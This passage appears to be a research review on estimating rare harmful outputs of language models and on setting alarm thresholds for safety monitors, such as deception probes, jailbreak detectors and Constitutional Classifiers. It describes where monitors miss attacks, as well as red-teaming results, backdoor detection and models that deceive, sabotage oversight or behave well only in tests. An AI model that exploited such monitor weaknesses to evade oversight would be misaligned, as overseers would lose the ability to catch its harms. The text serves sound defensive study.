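*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* directly estimates how often a model gives any harmful answer, instead of using the fixed harmful sentences. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully when it gave each a single answer chosen without randomness. When it gave 10,000 answers per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording also often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude when another model rephrased each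 query 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one query to Phi-4, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

Ordinary inputs can therefore reveal more than a short test suggests, if the tester samples many wordings and many answers. The same work used 30% of the reworded queries to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. The test was fairly easy because the random split put rewordings of almost every query in both sets, and the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

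*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes agents so that the method of Jones and colleagues predicts their highest risk scores more accurately.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined their own input distributions, so they knew exactly what the distributions were. The eight distributions included random hexadecimal characters and English words in random order. For each one, they asked how often a small language model would produce a particular token, choosing tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples per distribution, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

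The best-performing methods applied importance sampling to the inputs. They drew from a distribution in which the rare output was more common, then reweighted the results. Another method, activation extrapolation, used the model's internal state and didn't require finding an input that caused the output. Suppose an output requires two independent internal conditions, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. A sample of 65,000 inputs would contain each condition six or seven times, but almost certainly never both together. Multiplying their frequencies still gives the correct probability of the output, one in 100 million.

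This approach did worse than importance sampling in the experiments, although both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input. They also suggest using it to detect models that behave well only in tests. A developer could define an input distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive in use, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. An estimate above zero would be a warning, though it would not measure how often the model would fail in real use.

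Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability because it treats parts of the model's internal state as independent when they are only uncorrelated. The better method depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably choose the one that overestimates.

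Wu and Hilton's tests were still far from a chatbot's traffic, since their models had at most four layers, their inputs were tokens drawn independently, and each output was a single token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied a related method to current models and whole responses, estimating how often a model would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt. The method reaches a rare event in stages. It finds the 10% of prompts with the longest responses, explores similar prompts, finds the top 10% of those, and so on. If reaching the event takes three stages, its probability is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

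With 3,700 prompts, Eshra and colleagues estimated a failure probability of 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting. But the prompts were strings randomly assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the results varied drastically depending on which model supplied it. For one Nvidia model, the estimate was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

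### Dangerous traffic for self-driving cars

Engineers who test self-driving cars have better evidence of the natural distribution, because they can record how people drive. But crashes are so rare that a car would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate its safety. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, shortened testing with importance weighting. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real drivers, then trained a neural network to make one nearby vehicle do something dangerous at a critical moment, such as cutting in, while the other vehicles drove naturally.

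If P(x) is the probability of a sequence of events x in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, each crash counts as

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

of a crash. Suppose a driver would cut in at a certain moment with probability 1/10,000 in natural traffic and 1/10 in the test. A crash that follows counts as one thousandth of a crash. Adding up these weights and dividing by the number of tests gives the natural crash rate.

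In one simulation, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The tested car crashed in 0.321% of the dangerous tests and 0.0000158% of the natural ones, or about 20,000 times as often in the dangerous tests. After weighting, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives with natural tests and 91,000 with dangerous ones.

The dangerous tests reduced the amount of testing needed by a factor of about 2,100, much less than the increase in the crash rate. These figures imply about 30 crashes in the natural tests and 290 in the dangerous ones, so each weighted crash provided less information than an ordinary one. This happens when weights vary widely, because a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate the total. Feng and colleagues limited the problem by changing the traffic only at critical moments.

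They also tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated vehicles that its software treated as real. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

The weighted estimate is right on average if every crash that could happen in natural traffic has some chance of happening in the test. But a chance of one in a trillion meets that condition, and no tester would ever draw a crash that unlikely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage. When this happens, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester will have no sign that anything is missing.

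The natural distribution also has to be accurate. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, describe a simulated roundabout where cars keep different distances from each other than real cars do, which could make a self-driving car look safer than it is. When they trained a model on recorded driving, it imitated normal traffic well but produced far too many crashes, because the recordings contained so few dangerous moments. Even with plenty of ordinary driving data, they needed crash records from a roundabout in Michigan to correct the frequency of these rare events.

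Later work has kept this method and its requirements. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes weighted tests in a proposed driving exam, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) develops the same scheme. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead select recorded situations that represent normal driving and cover high-risk cases. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cautions that accelerated tests typically need detailed data, validated simulations or fully specified prior assumptions. Feng and colleagues modelled only other vehicles and the road layout, so their crash rates don't account for bad weather, for example.

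### A weighted estimate for a chatbot

The same arithmetic works for a chatbot if a developer suspects where the failures are. Suppose that questions about medicine doses in a rare language make up 0.01% of traffic, and that the model gives a dangerous answer to 0.1% of them. A developer who tests 100,000 such questions will see about 100 failures. The group's contribution to the overall failure rate is then

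0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

or one in ten million conversations. Chance alone would usually move this estimate by no more than 20% either way. To see 100 of these failures by random sampling, the developer would need about a billion conversations.

The estimate is only as accurate as the figure used for the group's share of traffic. If the true share is 0.1%, the failure occurs once in a million conversations, and if it is 0.001%, once in a hundred million. A tenfold error in the share produces a tenfold error in the estimate, and running more tests on the group doesn't correct it. The share can also change quickly if attackers learn that the group's questions cause the failure.

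Ordinary traffic is very useful for measuring the group's share of conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would probably contain none of the failures, but it would contain about 100 conversations from the group, enough to measure the share to within about 20%. The developer would need an accurate way to recognise them. A classifier that wrongly assigned one in 1,000 other conversations to the group would count about 1,100 instead of 100, and that error alone would make the answer 11 times too high, so people would have to check the flagged conversations. The test questions must also resemble the group's real questions, since an unusually hard set would inflate the 0.1% failure rate.

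The 100,000 targeted tests cannot detect failures outside the group. If other conversations fail once in a million for some unrelated reason, the true overall rate is 11 times the estimate. The developer could test a million ordinary conversations as well. If none of them failed, the 3/n bound would limit the failure rate outside the group to about three in a million, which is 30 times the group's contribution. The developer could then say that the overall rate is probably between 0.1 and 3.1 per million. The lower figure comes from the targeted tests, and the upper figure adds the limit from the ordinary tests, so further work on the known group would barely narrow the range.

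### Why WildChat and Petri rank models alike

Ordinary inputs might still show which models are more prone to rare failures, even if they don't trigger those failures. Sheahan and Carroll had models answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each answer was misaligned in any way. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, whose scenarios concern deception, sabotage of oversight and other serious misconduct.

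Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.973. If there were no ties, one model must have moved two places between the rankings, two others one place each, and the remaining eight not at all.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, and don't choose between them. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as complying too readily, making up facts or following instructions poorly, in which case the agreement would show only that both tests measure ordinary quality.

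The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, or at least requires fewer assumptions. A failure that occurs in one answer in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 answers, so the WildChat ranking must reflect common faults. The realistic versions of Petri's tests raised some models' scores and lowered another's, which shows that its overall score mixes different kinds of misconduct. Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. Both tests showed similar trends over time, and if newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two tests will rank them alike.

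Two smaller doubts concern the comparison itself. Sheahan and Carroll inferred some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. Their judge came from OpenAI and might have favoured OpenAI's models, although an older OpenAI judge ranked 15 models in nearly the same order.

Researchers could decide between the explanations most directly by splitting Petri's score. They would rank the models only by serious misconduct, such as deception or sabotage, and check whether the WildChat ranking still predicts the result. If the correlation stayed high, it would support the idea of a general tendency, but common faults would be the better explanation if it largely disappeared. The test would need enough serious cases per model to make the new ranking reliable, and it should compare models released at about the same time so that general progress can't produce the agreement.

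A stronger test would use failures from real deployments. A developer could rank its models by their results on WildChat before release, then count serious failures in a very large volume of production traffic. Unlike a comparison with Petri, this would show whether ordinary conversations predict the rare failures that users encounter. For a failure as rare as the dangerous dose answers, the developer would again need about a billion conversations per model.

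## Which inputs should set a monitor's alarm threshold

A developer who can't find every rare failure before release can still use a monitor to look for failures as they happen. A monitor is a program that scores each conversation for signs of harm and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Some monitors are language models that read the conversation. Others are probes, small statistical models that take as input a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). Probes require very little extra computation, because the language model computes its activations anyway.

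A monitor's developer needs harmless inputs to measure the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that raise an alarm, and harmful inputs to measure the detection rate, the share of harmful conversations that do. Logs contain plenty of harmless conversations but very few harmful ones, so developers get most of their harmful examples from hired attackers, published attacks or another language model. The monitor may then look accurate partly because it has learned to tell the sources apart. Researchers disagree about which source should determine the threshold.

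### From scores to a threshold

The usual procedure starts with the false-positive rate. Suppose a developer scores 10,000 harmless conversations and will accept alarms on 1% of them. The threshold is then the score that exactly 100 of them exceed. In general, for a collection C of harmless inputs and an accepted rate α,

threshold = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in C

The developer then counts how many harmful inputs score above the threshold. If too few do, the developer has to improve the monitor or accept more false alarms.

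Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless inputs. With 1,000 harmless conversations and an accepted rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on a single conversation. Even with an accepted rate of 5%, a threshold set on 200 prompts could by chance give a rate of up to about 9% on new prompts of the same kind, according to *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026). This is a reason to use logs, because few other sources are large enough for very low rates.

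### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose a service has ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90% of the harmful ones and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are right. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

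share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this formula to language models that monitor other models. Axelsson (1999) made the underlying argument earlier in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. In the example, perfect detection would raise the share of correct alarms only from 0.9% to 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

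Now suppose the developer measured the 0.1% false alarm rate on simple benchmark prompts, and the rate on real traffic is 1%. The monitor then raises about 100,000 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are correct falls to 0.09%. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the reviews would take over 8,000 hours a day instead of about 840. A test on harmful inputs would not reveal the problem, because the detection rate is unchanged.

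### Thresholds set on benchmark prompts

Errors of this size do occur. Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors on four open-weight models. Four of the detectors read the model's internal state, and the fifth measured perplexity over short stretches of text. The researchers set each threshold to give 5% false positives on prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in the public collections ToxicChat and WildChat.

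For MTK, the detector studied most closely, the false-positive rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 5%. The rates were high because Dolly prompts, which were used to set the thresholds, received lower scores than users' prompts. For two of the detectors, this may be partly because Dolly also supplied some of their examples of harmless text. The small size of the calibration set explains little of the problem, since MTK's false-positive rate was lower when the threshold was set on equally few ToxicChat prompts. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak also made little difference.

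Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but on Llama 2 its average detection rate across twelve families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The threshold that produced the higher detection rate had also flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which is still far too high for the service with ten million conversations, none of the detectors that read internal states had an average detection rate above 41.6%.

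Those detectors looked much better by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best average was 0.962. But AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones that no service could tolerate. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but detected only 11.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At a rate of 7.6%, it detected all of them. The missed attacks had scored just below the first threshold, so a small change in the harmless prompts used to set the threshold could move detection from 11.4% to 100%, or back.

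The choice of harmless prompts can also change which monitor looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scores a monitor by the share of harmful prompts it blocks minus the share of harmless prompts it blocks. With ordinary harmless prompts, one text monitor scored 87 points and another scored 80. With harmless prompts chosen to look suspicious, the first scored 22 and the second 71. A developer who tested only on ordinary prompts would slightly prefer the first monitor, even though it does far worse when harmless prompts look suspicious.

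*SpecGuard* (2026), a study of a detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), found that the detector's signal remained useful across chat, mathematics, code and summaries, but the right threshold differed among them. It recommends keeping the detector and recalibrating it on representative traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues' results suggest that recalibration is necessary, but that it may also show the detector was never good enough.

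### Deception probes

A deception probe checks a model's activations for signs that the model is stating something it represents as false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set the threshold for such a probe on ordinary chat data. This is a reasonable way to estimate how often the probe would flag ordinary chats, but it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest agent, such as one reporting a failed task or discussing someone else's lie.

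A small change in the threshold can greatly change how much a monitor detects. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for one of its probes, which looked for falsification in records of agents' work. The probe detected 56.8% of the positive records when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

These false-positive rates are per turn, but a reviewer deals with whole sessions. If a session has 30 neutral turns, each with an independent 2% chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^30, or 45%. Turns in one session are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. A developer who wants to limit false alarms per session should therefore use whole sessions to set the threshold.

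Newer probes are considerably stronger. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts and report an AUROC of up to 0.997 at distinguishing a model's true hidden goal from other goals. They concede that the training data are largely artificial, mostly simple evaluations or settings unrealistic for leading models in use. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" A probe can evidently learn from artificial data to rank lies above honest answers, but such data are a much weaker basis for setting a threshold, which depends on the highest-scoring honest answers in real use.

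It is also unclear whether one probe can cover every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes on ten datasets and found that the best probe varied by dataset. On one dataset, choosing a probe matched to the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374 (worse than guessing) to 0.697.

### The interpretability illusion

Researchers who study activations had met a similar problem several years earlier. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to interpret individual neurons in BERT, a Google language model. They fed it a large collection of sentences and read the ten that activated a given neuron most strongly.

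Neuron 221 in the last layer appeared to respond to different things in different collections of text. The Quora sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and often began with a date, and those from a collection of novels showed characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

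Annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets of top sentences for single neurons and 82% of those for random directions (arbitrary combinations of neurons), compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. So even a random direction usually looked meaningful within one collection of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the way BERT groups similar sentences together. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal space, and the sentences furthest along any direction within that region tend to be close together and share a topic.

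A linear probe also scores text along a direction, so it carries the same risk. A direction that separates lies from honest answers in one dataset might represent, say, exam-style questions in another. Training on labelled examples gives better evidence of what a direction represents than reading ten sentences does, but only for the datasets the examples came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing any interpretation on several datasets. For a monitor, at least one of these should come from the traffic it will watch.

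### Gemini probes and long inputs

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of errors:

50 × (false-positive rate on ordinary prompts) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

They set the thresholds using short prompts, then applied them to other kinds of input, including synthetic prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens and were mostly code.

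| How the probe combines its scores for individual tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Sum of the highest scores from 20 separate detectors | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

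The three probes look fairly similar on short prompts, but on long ones the first misses nearly every attack and the second flags most harmless prompts. The first averages scores across the prompt, which dilutes the signal because a request of 1,000 tokens makes up only about a thousandth of a long prompt. The second takes the highest score, so each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

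Kramár and colleagues chose the third design for further work. It handled long prompts well without training on them, but it still flagged 6.7% of harmless short questions about cybersecurity, about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. The monitor would therefore wrongly flag security professionals who ask such questions much more often than it flags the average user.

The weights in the sum express a judgement about how bad missed attacks are relative to false alarms, and no collection of inputs, however realistic, can determine which weights are right. In the service with ten million conversations, one percentage point of false alarms is 100,000 conversations, and ten points of missed attacks is ten conversations. The formula treats these as equally bad, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which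 would make one missed attack count as much as 2,000 false alarms. With that weight, the third design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks. They raised the weight because the probes were missing too many attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that block requests and answers about weapons capable of mass harm. Another model generates their training data from written rules about permitted and prohibited content. For a version covering chemical weapons, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, chose the combination of thresholds that detected the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives within limits on WildChat and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The classifiers then increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in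 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They also helped block over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from their training, compared with 14% without them.

The best-known result from this work and the 0.38% figure come from different versions of the monitor. In over 3,000 estimated hours, people hired to attack a prototype found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the old attacks against an improved version, which refused about 1.74% of traffic and blocked more of the attacks than the prototype had. They caution that those attacks had not targeted the improved version.

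*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both false alarms and resistance to attack for one system. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic during a month when Anthropic recorded its decisions without acting on them. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. An earlier design had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. If the new system were just as vulnerable as the earlier one, attackers would still find at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time, so the results are at best suggestive evidence that it is more robust. The evidence about false alarms is much stronger because it comes from a month of real use.

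Refusal rates were higher on WildChat than on Claude's production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier designs so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the designs refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. This error is smaller than the one Tehabsim and colleagues found with Dolly, and it is safer for users because it leads to fewer refusals than intended. However, both designs could have used a looser threshold, and perhaps caught more attacks, without refusing more than 0.1% of production traffic.

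### The case for calibrating on logs

The strongest reason to set a threshold using logs is that the false-positive rate depends on how often each kind of harmless conversation occurs, and only logs record this. A few harmful conversations in the logs hardly affect the measured rate at ordinary thresholds. If 100 conversations in ten million are harmful, they can add at most 0.001 percentage points.

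But an average over all traffic hides how false alarms are distributed. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked an additional 3.4% of harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry, about nine times the increase on Claude.ai traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. A chemist could find the product almost unusable even if the overall false alarm rate were very low. Developers can partly address this by setting a separate limit for each profession or subject, but only for customers whose conversations they keep, and only if the logs contain enough examples.

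Logs also go out of date. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied monitors that check a whole week of traffic for signs that many accounts are working together to copy a model. Thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless weeks flagged 12% of later ones, because later weeks contained more extreme users and overall traffic had drifted. Shuffling individual accounts to create more test weeks did not help, since it destroyed the trends and clusters of real weeks. Resampling complete past weeks worked better, but most monitors still raised too many alarms.

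A more serious limitation of harmless logs is that they can't be used to measure how many attacks a monitor detects. In Tehabsim and colleagues' study, one detector tested on the Mistral model with the threshold from Dolly had a false-positive rate below 3% on real users' prompts, but it detected only 3.7% of attacks.

### The case for calibrating on attackers

A developer could set the threshold to catch the attacks the monitor must detect and accept whatever false alarms result. This makes sense when a single miss could be catastrophic, especially as past traffic is a poor guide to new attacks. But without a limit on false alarms, a monitor can block a large share of traffic, as happened with the prototype that refused 44%.

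Attack data also cover only the attacks that somebody tried. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful examples that MTK uses for comparison with examples resembling one family of attacks. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and did not improve detection of the targeted family. A developer who tunes a monitor to last month's attacks could therefore weaken it against others. The study used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker with a larger budget would probably do better.

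The two approaches conflict less if an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues built a system with a first classifier that needs little computing power and a more accurate second one. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming, and it passed about 10% of traffic to the second classifier. They set the second threshold using WildChat, and the whole system refused 0.036% of production traffic. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some computing time, so it makes sense to set that threshold using attacks, while the second threshold determines how many users receive a refusal. But the second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses.

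After release, developers can use alarms to estimate how much harmful traffic they receive, but the estimate also depends on the detection rate measured on attack data. If reviewers confirm 90 true alarms a day and the detection rate is 90%, there are about 100 harmful conversations a day. If real attackers are harder to detect than the hired ones and the true detection rate is 45%, the same 90 alarms imply 200 harmful conversations, 110 of them undetected. A reviewer who read unflagged conversations at random would find a harmful one in about every 91,000. It would be more efficient to read mostly conversations that scored just below the threshold and weight the results, as in the tests of self-driving cars. This would still tend to miss harmful conversations with very low scores.
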